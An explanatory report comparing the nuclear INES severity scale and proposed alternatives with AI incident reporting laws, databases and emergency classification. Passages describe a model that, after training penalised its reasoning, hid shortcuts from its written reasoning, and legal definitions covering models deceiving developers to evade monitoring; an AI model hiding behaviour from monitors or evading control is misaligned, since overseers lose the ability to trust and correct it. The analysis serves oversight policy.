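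## Proposals to make the severity scale quicker or finer

After Fukushima, critics complained that INES ratings came too slowly and that the scale gave the accident the same top rating as Chernobyl. The IAEA dealt mostly with the first complaint, in an annex to its 2014 guidance. Researchers outside the agency responded to the second by proposing other ways to measure an accident's severity.

### Rating an accident that is still developing

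The IAEA advises raters to go through all three INES criteria, even when they know little about some of them. If they cannot settle on a level, they can publish a range or a lower limit. The agency uses the first days at Fukushima as its example:

| Criterion | What officials knew | Levels still possible |
|---|---|---|
| People and the environment | Nothing about the size of any release | 0 to 7 |
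| Barriers and controls | The fuel rods were compromised, but nobody knew how badly | 0 to 5 |
| Defence in depth | The reactors had no cooling | 3 |
| Overall | | 3 to 7 |

Because the highest result on any criterion counts, the loss of cooling alone made the accident at least Level 3. It could have been as high as Level 7, because a large release might have happened that no one could confirm. NISA first rated the accident Level 3, the bottom of this range, based on the criterion with the firmest evidence. The IAEA now warns against focusing on the criteria that raters know most about.

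The IAEA thinks "at least Level 5" might have been appropriate once it was clear that fuel had melted, although the extent of the melting and the size of the release were still unknown. With this wording, the announced rating would have gone from "at least Level 3" to "at least Level 5" to Level 7, and neither change would have looked like a correction.

The IAEA also advises countries to explain whether a change in rating means that the accident has got better or worse, that new information has arrived, or that experts have refined an earlier estimate. In April 2011 the main reason was new information. Countries should also keep issuing updates when nothing has changed, partly so that outside experts are less tempted to guess. The final rating will probably have to wait until the emergency response has ended.

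The agency's advice to rate an event as soon as possible conflicts with its advice to make few changes to the rating afterwards. Giving the rating as a range eases the conflict because new information can narrow the range without contradicting it. But a government that announced every narrowing would still be changing its rating every few days.

Another change is that when one earthquake or storm causes releases from several reactors at a site, raters should add the releases together and give the site a single rating under the first criterion. For example, if three reactors each release the equivalent of 300 TBq of iodine-131, each release is Level 4 on its own, but the total of 900 TBq is Level 5. The single rating better describes the situation of people downwind, who are exposed to the total. Raters still assess damage inside the plant and lost safety provisions separately for each reactor.

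### Would "at least Level 3" have informed anyone?

A rating of "at least Level 3" would have informed very few people. By the time NISA posted its first rating, everyone within 10 km was already under orders to leave, and hardly anyone following the news would still have thought Levels 0, 1 or 2 possible.

The lower limit also came entirely from defence in depth. Any large power reactor that loses all means of cooling its fuel while running will be "at least Level 3", so the phrase conveys little more than "the reactors have lost their cooling". That sentence is easier to understand, but the Japanese government left it out when it announced the nuclear emergency.

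The level's name is also a problem, because Level 3 is officially a "serious incident", not an accident. The IAEA advises against giving a rating that does not fit the other information, such as a low level alongside a statement that a major event has happened. Rating an event "at least Level 3" comes close to going against this advice.

Journalists and foreign governments would have known from the start that the level could rise without conditions at the plant getting worse, and the words "at least" are harder to overlook than the brackets NISA used.

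A limit is more informative when it rules out something people have reason to believe or fear. From a rating of "at least Level 5", the public would have known that the accident was at best comparable to Three Mile Island. An upper limit can be even more useful. For minor events, the IAEA suggests stating early that the rating is no higher than Level 2, which can stop rumours before the exact level is known.

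### A scale with no top level

David Smythe, an emeritus professor of geophysics at the University of Glasgow, thought that INES needed replacing as a measure of large releases. Smythe (2011), in *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale*, proposed the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale (NAMS), which is modelled on earthquake magnitudes:

M = log₁₀(20R)

Here R is the amount of radioactive material released into the air outside the site, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent. A release ten times larger scores one point higher. Smythe chose the factor of 20 so that 500 TBq, the top of Level 4, scores exactly 4.0. Level 5 releases therefore score between 4.0 and 5.0, Level 6 between 5.0 and 6.0, and Level 7 above 6.0.

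Smythe scored 33 accidents. The table shows the four largest and two others for comparison.

| Accident | INES level | Release used by Smythe (TBq) | NAMS magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 7 | 5,200,000 | 8.0 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 5 | 3,700,000 | 7.9 |
| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | 7 | 1,592,000 | 7.5 |
| Kyshtym, 1957 | 6 | 1,000,000 | 7.3 |
| Rocky Flats, US, 1957 | 5 (Smythe's estimate) | 7,800 | 5.2 |
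| Windscale, 1957 | 5 | 1,786 | 4.6 |

One of Smythe's three criticisms of INES was that it makes no distinctions above Level 7. NAMS does separate Chernobyl from Fukushima, and on NISA's estimate of April 2011 the gap would have been wider, with Fukushima at 6.9. When journalists ask why two Level 7 accidents can have such different consequences, the IAEA's suggested answer is that ratings at Levels 6 and 7 depend only on the release, and that the wind, the population and the protective actions account for the rest. That is true, but it does not answer the criticism, because the Chernobyl and Fukushima releases themselves differed by a factor of about 8 to 14 on Japan's April estimates.

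Smythe considered it a more serious flaw that INES mixes magnitude with intensity, which seismologists measure separately. An earthquake has one magnitude, which measures its size at the source, but its intensity, the effect on people, varies from place to place. Radiation dose varies in the same way, so a single level cannot describe it for a whole region.

This criticism applies to only part of INES. For large releases, the IAEA deliberately rates the source and ignores the doses, much as seismologists do when they measure an earthquake's magnitude. INES mixes source and dose lower on the scale, where doses to a few people can set the level, and in its rule that an event gets the highest level reached under any criterion. Level 5 can therefore mean a large release, a melted core or several deaths. Smythe proposed using NAMS for the release and turning INES into a true intensity scale, which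 would give the dose at a particular place and time in Roman numerals.

The third criticism was that INES is a public relations tool. Smythe, in *Nuclear accidents*, a summary for general readers, called the scale "not fit for purpose" and the IAEA essentially a trade association for nuclear power. The IAEA is an intergovernmental body, not a trade association, although its statute includes promoting nuclear energy. The agency also says openly that INES exists for communication. Smythe's better point was that the IAEA's list of what to tell the public about an event omits the estimated size of the release. A country could easily publish that figure beside the level.

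### Three Mile Island and the noble gases

Three Mile Island is out of place near the top of Smythe's list. NAMS rates the accident almost level with Chernobyl and above Fukushima, even though the containment held.

The score comes from the wrong kind of release figure. Smythe (2011), in *Appendix*, started from the NRC's estimate of 10 million curies (370,000 TBq). Smythe believed that the authorities had underreported the release, so he multiplied that estimate by ten and put the result directly into the formula. Both figures are totals for all the radioactive material released, but the formula requires iodine-131 equivalent, and the appendix shows no conversion.

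The conversion matters a great deal here because most of the release was noble gas. *Radiobiological shot noise explains Three Mile Island biodosimetry* (Datesman, 2020) gives about 22 million curies for xenon-133 alone, which matches one of the higher totals Smythe cites. The INES factor for noble gases is effectively zero, and Smythe says NAMS uses the INES factors. On that basis, the xenon adds nothing to the score, whether 10 million or 100 million curies were released.

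The remainder is small. The INES manual infers from the low doses that the release was orders of magnitude below the Level 4 threshold. In Smythe's version, Level 4 starts at 50 TBq, which scores 3.0, so a release a hundred times smaller scores 1.0. Three Mile Island would have had to release about twice as much iodine-131 as Chernobyl did to reach 7.9 through that isotope alone.

Smythe treated the 1999 accident at Tokaimura differently. The reported release was about 160 TBq of noble gases and 2 TBq of iodine, but Smythe counted only the iodine, which gave a magnitude of 1.6. Counting only the iodine from Three Mile Island would have removed it from the group of catastrophic accidents.

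Smythe defended the score by citing studies that found raised cancer rates downwind of the plant and arguing that the authorities had suppressed evidence. The doses are still disputed. Datesman argues that tests on residents' chromosomes indicate doses of nearly 1,000 mSv, although physical measurements indicated less than about 2 mSv. If the higher figure is right, the IAEA may have been wrong to set the factor for noble gases at zero. That would justify changing the factor for every accident on both scales, but not leaving out the conversion for a single accident.

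Smythe's score for Kyshtym seems to have the same problem. Smythe took 1,000,000 TBq from a range of published totals, again without showing a conversion. The INES manual's worked example gives an equivalent of about 20,500 TBq, which would score 5.6 instead of 7.3.

These two scores support Smythe's main finding that four accidents score far higher than the rest and that one like them can be expected every 12 to 15 years. Without Three Mile Island and Kyshtym, two such accidents remain in about 60 years, or one every 30 years. Smythe gives the same interval for INES Level 7 accidents, and had criticised INES for underestimating how often catastrophes happen.

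Even with correct inputs, NAMS would miss much of what INES covers. The core melt at Three Mile Island would score about 1 because the containment worked. The Davis-Besse incident, in which corrosion nearly broke through the reactor vessel, would have no magnitude, because nothing escaped and the logarithm of zero is undefined. NAMS also leaves out most releases into water. It could be a useful supplement for large releases into the air, but it could not replace the other INES criteria.

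### Do the levels match the cost?

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) tested INES by comparing its levels with the costs of nuclear accidents. They listed 174 accidents since 1946 and estimated the cost of each, including property damage, clean-up, evacuation, lost production, fines and 6 million dollars for each death.

If each level stood for ten times the severity of the one below, costs should rise about tenfold per level, but they rose by a factor of only about 2.7. Level 3 and Level 4 events did not differ clearly in cost, and Fukushima, at roughly 166 billion dollars, would have needed a level of 10.6 to fit the trend.

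The figure of 10.6 does not show that Japan got the rating wrong, because INES does not measure cost, as Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge. Cost depends on land prices and on how many people the government moves, so a cautious evacuation would make an accident look more severe. Cost is a sensible measure for an insurer, or for a government deciding how much liability cover to require, and the study was mainly about risks of that kind.

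They also compared INES with Smythe's magnitudes and concluded that countries had rated large releases too low. They found that the four largest releases form a separate class of runaway disasters, which they call "dragon kings". Both findings rely partly on the doubtful scores for Three Mile Island and Kyshtym. The "dragon kings" result was only just statistically significant, with 15 accidents in the sample, and might well disappear if two of the four scores were corrected.

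Wheatley and colleagues have a stronger case when they complain about missing data. Only about 40 per cent of the accidents they listed had an INES level. The share was 74 per cent in Western Europe and 20 per cent in North America. Some gaps are expected because many of the accidents happened before INES existed and the United States initially made limited use of the scale. But the IAEA publishes no historical database of ratings, so outsiders cannot easily check whether countries apply the scale consistently. Wheatley and colleagues want a published score for every accident.

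The IAEA rejects statistical comparisons of safety between plants or countries, arguing that countries report minor events differently and that serious events are too rare. These are good reasons not to rank countries by their ratings, but they do not justify withholding old ratings from the public. A complete archive would help researchers find inconsistent ratings, including any that resulted from a country's interest in a low rating.

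### Countries rate their own accidents

A government has a reason to prefer a low rating for an accident on its own territory. Wheatley and colleagues add that the IAEA, which runs the scale, also promotes nuclear power, so readers can't assume that INES data are objective. They found that INES levels fell more sharply than costs after 1980, which they think may indicate underrating. The evidence is weak because INES dates from 1990, so the levels for earlier accidents were all assigned in hindsight.

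The IAEA accepts that ratings can come under pressure. When a plant's operator and its regulator use INES to agree on how significant an event was, the operator may want a lower level and the regulator may push for a higher one than the facts justify. The agency also notes that the operator may know the most about an event but be the least trusted to rate it. Its examples of good practice include having the regulator agree to every rating and using staff who do not run the plant.

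Those safeguards all operate inside one country. An IAEA advisory committee reviews internationally reported events and looks for places where the rules need clarifying, but it does not issue authoritative ratings.

The IAEA also "strongly recommended" that other countries refrain from "second guessing" by offering their own ratings, and drafted a statement for them to use instead. In it, a foreign regulator explains that only the organisations managing the event have the detailed information needed for a rating, and expresses confidence that they will publish one as soon as they can.

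This restraint is partly justified because several competing levels would confuse people, and in March 2011 foreign experts had less information about the plant than NISA did. But the French regulator's Level 6 was closer to the eventual Level 7 than Japan's Level 5 was. If every foreign regulator had read out the IAEA's statement, the public would have heard only the less accurate level. It is also strange to ask a regulator to promise confidence when it may have doubts.

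A review after the emergency would avoid most of the confusion. For instance, a panel from other countries could publish its own assessment if a country missed the IAEA's six-month target for a final rating. Japan's provisional Level 7 rating would have been an obvious first case.

### What residents would have known

At 20:50 on 11 March 2011, Fukushima Prefecture ordered everyone within 2 km of the plant to leave. The table shows what each proposal could have offered at that moment and what it could have added later.

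| Proposal | At 20:50 on 11 March | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limits on the INES level | "At least Level 3" | "At least Level 5", then Level 7 |
| NAMS | No figure, because nobody had estimated a release | 6.9 in April on NISA's estimate, 7.5 in October on a newer one |
| Smythe's local intensity scale | Little to measure, because the major release had not begun | A separate value for each town |
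| Ranking by cost | No figure | About 166 billion dollars |
| Ratings by other countries | The same uncertainty, with less information | Level 6 from France within days |

All five proposals could improve the description of the accident, mostly after the fact. Smythe thought that a magnitude could be updated instantly, and that if release data were not available straight after an accident, people should ask why. At Fukushima they were not available because the power loss had disabled the instruments.

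The local intensity scale comes closest to helping residents, because its ratings would differ from one town to the next. It might have drawn attention to Iitate, where monitoring found high radiation on 15 March. But officials already had those readings. They lacked a rule for when a reading required an evacuation order, and converting the readings to the scale's Roman numerals would not have provided one.

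The only rating available that evening was "at least Level 3". That rating would also have been true of Fukushima Daini, 12 km to the south, where workers restored cooling and prevented an accident.

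## Reporting and rating AI incidents after they happen

"AI incident classification" can mean any of three tasks. A company decides whether the law requires it to report an event, an editor decides whether the event belongs in a public database, and a researcher rates its severity. If criminals steal an AI model and someone gets hurt as a result, the developer may have to report it to a state agency, but the public may never hear of it and researchers may never rate it.

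INES is used only to rate events. Reporting duties look more like emergency classes because they have deadlines, but most apply only after someone has been harmed.

### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's law has been in force since January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

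- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

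A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

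New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 was signed on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The table draws on the texts of both laws, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

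| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough for a reasonable belief | The developer knows enough for a reasonable belief |
| Report due within | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
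| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |

The 24-hour reports go to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police.

California's reporting period may also start later than New York's or Illinois's, because SB 53 does not define "discovering". A developer could argue that it had not discovered an incident until it finished investigating. New York and Illinois make that argument harder because their periods start once the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, much as the NRC's 15-minute period starts with the first clear indications of an emergency.

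The 24-hour limit applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, which makes it less of an emergency warning than it seems. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a model that can help people make biological weapons. The theft meets none of the four definitions until someone is injured, so neither deadline applies before then. A nuclear plant would declare an emergency at the equivalent stage, when barriers have failed but nothing has escaped. Deception by a model is the only one of the four kinds of incident that a developer must report before anyone is harmed.

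*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) criticises this design. It argues that stolen weights, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of developer control should count immediately, whether or not harm has followed. As a precedent, it cites the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox.

California's SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law's definitions, a cyberattack by a model that injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage is reportable only if it meets the deception test. Later that month the governor ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. In November the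 state announced its next steps on mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Those standards could eventually widen the reporting duty.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, and for the most capable general-purpose models.

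Article 73 covers high-risk systems. Their providers must report a "serious incident", which is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The final deadline is counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

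For general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, Article 55 requires a report to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for companies that choose to sign it. These deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Kind of incident | Article 73 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
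| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

Article 73 also allows only two days to report breaches of EU law that are widespread across member states. The code's five-day limit explicitly includes the theft of model weights and does not mention injury, so it should apply to the theft that the American laws do not cover.

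Article 73 will probably have little effect for another year. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed its rules for those systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the delay covers the first three sections of the act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but the postponed sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk.

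### What happens after a report

Officials in the three states must review the reports and may pass them on to other authorities. The reporting rules don't require anyone to switch off a model, warn the public or protect people. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents, but they write it themselves.

The legislatures differ slightly on what the reports are for. California's legislature found that reporting helps the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". New York's adopted the same passage but shortened the phrase to "monitor effectively".

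New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one. California caps its penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The EU goes further by requiring action after an Article 73 report. The provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and national authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of being notified. This process resembles a product recall more than an emergency response. If the provider takes the 15 days allowed for the report, 22 days could pass between its discovery of the incident and the authorities' measures.

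AI incident reports are confidential by default, unlike the INES ratings that governments send to the IAEA for publication. California, New York and Illinois all exempt the reports from their public-records laws and plan to issue only anonymised summaries. The first summaries are due on 1 January 2027 in California, a year later in New York and a year after that in Illinois. In the EU, nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the reports, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

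### What counts as an incident in a database

Most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from databases that collect news reports. The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a non-profit group, deliberately accepts alleged harms and near-harms in which an AI system is implicated, so editors do not have to establish what caused the harm before they add an entry.

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) grades actual and potential harm separately. An event that causes harm is an AI incident, a serious AI incident or an AI disaster, which disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. An event that could plausibly lead to harm is an AI hazard or a serious AI hazard. This is the nearest AI equivalent of INES's distinction between accidents and weakened safety, but the OECD sets no numerical thresholds for the grades.

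Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classifies physical or financial harm that has happened as an "event", an imminent risk of such harm as a "near-miss", and a risk that is not imminent as an "issue".

An entry in one of these databases can cover one case or many, so the number of entries does not measure the amount of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of instances rose at least five thousandfold. Most of the increase in instances probably comes from a few entries that summarise large numbers of cases, such as one based on a statement by OpenAI about its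 users.

Incident counts also rise when journalists take more interest or when more people use AI. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm and exposure separately, and ask whether harm is growing faster than use. They recommend leaving the trend unclassified when the evidence is too weak to tell.

### The closest thing to a severity scale

AI incidents seem to have no established severity scale modelled on INES or on earthquake magnitudes. The closest is the scale in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which runs from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") and is based on CSET's taxonomy.

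*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how a language model rates the severity of AI incidents. The model first summarises the news reports on an incident and lists the harms. It then rates the severity of each harm using only that list, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors. The ratings cover ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and harm to democratic norms.

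The tracker therefore gives each incident a set of ratings instead of one level. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), a statistical study of the tracker's data, also distinguishes direct, indirect and inferred severity for each category, which makes 30 ratings for each of about 1,500 incidents. These ratings keep more detail than an INES level, but they would not fit in a headline.

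*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, adapted the scale and published the anchors for its levels. For physical harm, the top level, Level 5, begins at more than a million deaths, whereas INES reaches Level 6 if radiation kills more than about 30 people. Such a high threshold suits experts who are comparing possible catastrophes, but nearly all the incidents that have actually happened fall into the lower levels.

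### Do raters agree with each other?

A severity level is useful only if different people would give the same one. Nobody seems to have tested this properly for the MIT ratings. In preliminary spot checks, Mylius found that about 20 per cent of incidents may have a rating 1 or 2 points away from a human's, and a few were further off. A 2-point error on a five-point scale is the difference between a moderate incident and a catastrophic one. Errors were more common in categories that depend on wording, such as civil rights, than in those with numbers.

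Other studies have measured agreement on related tasks, with very different results:

| Study | What people rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Farsight* | Severity of harms that an AI application might cause | Barely better than chance |
| *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | Real incidents involving children | Acceptable on the type of harm, moderate on whether to flag a worst case |
| *Beyond the Mandate* | Security threats to a system for payments by AI agents | 92.5 per cent of ratings fell in the same severity band as the original |

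The way raters were questioned probably explains much of the gap. In *Farsight* (2024), raters said how strongly they agreed that "this harm is severe", with no definition of "severe". Their average kappa was 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight raters answered 21 narrower questions about each threat, and a formula converted their answers into a severity band.

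INES raters also answer narrower questions first, then use the manual to find the level. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), in which coders applied a written scheme to 150 real incidents, falls between the other two. Its result is probably the best guide to what AI incident raters could expect, because news reports of real events leave out more than descriptions of software flaws do.

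### No equivalent of the becquerel

INES raters can compare two radioactive releases by converting both into equivalent amounts of iodine-131. A wrongful arrest, a stolen password and a death have no such common unit, and Mylius does not claim that Level 3 in one category of the tracker is equivalent to Level 3 in another. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* points out that the levels within a category are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced, so they cannot safely be added or averaged either.

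In the survey's version of the scale, Level 5 begins at a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of financial loss. If people compared the categories anyway and treated these thresholds as equivalent, each death would count for 100,000 dollars. Wheatley and colleagues used 6 million dollars per death in their study of nuclear accidents. At that value, a million deaths would equal 6 trillion dollars, 60 times the survey's financial threshold.

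A scale can give each event a single level even without a common unit. INES has no common unit for radioactive releases, melted fuel and failed safety systems, so it rates an event on each and keeps the highest result. An AI scale could do the same if experts first agreed on what should count as equally serious across categories. That would be a judgement about values more than a measurement, and Gomez and colleagues warn that easily counted harms, such as deaths and property damage, tend to get more attention.

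### What if nobody knows whether AI caused it?

Investigators often have to establish first whether an event was an AI incident at all. When a reactor releases caesium, nuclear investigators may not know how much escaped, but they know which plant it came from.

Gomez and colleagues tested a framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. Of the ten incidents they put through it, five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

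One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. Another was a school shooting. OpenAI's internal systems had flagged the attacker's violent conversations, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The framework discards this case because the AI system could have helped detect the danger but did not cause it.

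Discarding a case is reasonable if AI had no role, but less so if nobody knows yet whether it did. A lower limit, such as "at least Level 3" on INES, does not help when the event may not belong on the scale at all. A confidence label on each causal claim would work better, because a database editor could then record both grave harm and doubtful AI involvement. Gomez and colleagues note that researchers have proposed such labels.

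### Harm without a single event

Unlike a nuclear accident, some of the harm that people attribute to AI has no specific place or starting time and is spread across a very large number of small interactions.

Gomez and colleagues discuss two examples. Users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak, including images of minors. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Some people in any population as large as ChatGPT's user base will be ill, so the figure does not establish how many of them the chatbot made worse.

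Neither example fits a scheme that assesses one incident at a time. SB 53 counts deaths and damage "arising from a single incident", so separate small harms never add up to a catastrophic risk, however many there are. European financial regulation, by contrast, requires banks to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

Combined cases are still hard to rate. Gomez and colleagues write that both examples passed their severity test, which requires Level 4, when they considered the individual cases together, but that neither reached Level 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored Level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for adding up those scores. INES has no such rule either, but its raters rarely need one because a large release usually outweighs everything else.

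For harms that occur continuously, Gomez and colleagues propose adapting the way banks handle fraud. Banks expect a certain amount of fraud and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. Similarly, AI companies would report when the rate of a harm rose abnormally. This would require agreed definitions and a reliable baseline, and the companies currently hold most of the data.

### Near misses

Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that required companies to report near misses. One of their ten cases shows why near misses matter. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 e-mail addresses, along with 1.5 million access tokens that an attacker could have used to take over accounts. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at Level 2 or 3 and the potential harm at Level 4 or 5.

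INES rates near misses under defence in depth, which requires raters to know a plant's safeguards and how often its designers expected each kind of event that would challenge them. AI developers have no shared list of safeguards and no accepted failure rates, so a rater would have little basis for rating a near miss.

### Two events on which the schemes struggle

The first test case is from the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there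 is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

The second is a training error that Google described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Google was penalising a model for taking shortcuts, and accidentally also applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google reported no harm to anyone outside the company.

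The table shows the likely result under each scheme. The three state laws appear together because their definitions match, although only California's was in force when either event happened.

| Scheme | Minab strike | Google's training error |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| EU AI Act | Outside its scope | Not a serious incident, because no harm followed |
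| OECD definitions | A serious incident if AI contributed | At most a hazard |
| AI Incident Database | Qualifies, because alleged harm is enough | Doubtful |
| MIT scale | High for physical harm, but below Level 5 | Little or nothing to rate |

Military use explains part of the first column. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the state laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. INES also leaves out military activities. The framework tested by Gomez and colleagues follows the law's exclusions, and it discarded a case, listed in AIID, about Israel's reported use of AI to choose targets.

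Even without the exclusion, the Minab strike would probably not be reportable under SB 53. The death toll is well above 50, but the model would also have had to act without meaningful human oversight, evade control or help with a weapon of mass destruction. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

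The reporting laws have another weakness in this case. Their deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, but at Minab only the military would know what the software had contributed, so a duty that falls only on developers fails. That duty does work in the opposite situation, which Gomez and colleagues worry about, where developers see a danger that outsiders do not.

The harm at Minab is easy to grade, since that many radiation deaths would be Level 6 on INES. But the rating would describe the strike, not the AI system's part in it. If investigators find that the software made no difference, the event would not belong on an AI scale. Anyone publishing a level before investigators reach a finding would have to state the doubt about causation as prominently as the number.

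Google's error is the reverse case, with a clear cause and no victims. It came closest to triggering a legal duty to report under the fourth definition in SB 53, which covers models that deceive their developers. But a model that leaves a shortcut out of its written reasoning is not necessarily using a deceptive technique, and nothing in Google's account indicates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

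The error still weakened a safeguard, because developers read a model's reasoning to find out what it is doing. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen far fewer shortcuts and might have concluded that the penalty was working.

INES raters would treat this as a fault in defence in depth and ask what else could have caught the hidden shortcuts, and how likely a shortcut was to do real damage before anyone noticed. The event might rate a 0 or a 1 if several independent checks remained, but it would rate higher if the written reasoning was the only check on a model with access to important systems. Google published unusually precise figures for how much the safeguard had weakened, but none of the AI schemes has a level that corresponds to them.

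## Classifying an AI emergency while it is under way

No AI scheme in force in December 2026 appears to work like the nuclear emergency classes. An equivalent scheme would require a named person to declare a level as soon as staff saw preset conditions, and each level would trigger actions agreed in advance. Governments, AI companies and researchers have each developed parts of such a scheme.

### What governments have planned

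In October, Britain's AI minister told Parliament that officials were still "developing our plans" for cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, cause serious harm (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The government wants to be able to establish quickly what has gone wrong, contain the risk and support the people affected. The Cabinet Office warns in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that such an incident could develop faster and spread wider than the ones governments are designed to handle. That is a good reason to make decisions beforehand, as nuclear plants do.

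Proposals in the United States focus more on emergency powers than on emergency planning. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that recommendations released by the Governor of California on 18 November would let the state order an immediate AI shutdown in an emergency. A day later, three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act, which would create authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

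Neither proposal is law. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that the published summaries don't specify what evidence would count as an emergency or a serious and immediate danger. An official with such a power could choose whether to act, and would have to work out the criteria under pressure. Under emergency action levels (EALs), by contrast, staff must declare the class once they see the condition.

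China has probably come closest to a system for classifying AI emergencies as they happen. In September 2025 its national cybersecurity standards body, TC260, issued emergency-response guidelines for generative AI services. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, such as data leaks and cyberattacks, and rank their severity. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* describes a December 2024 draft that covered both incident grading and the response process.

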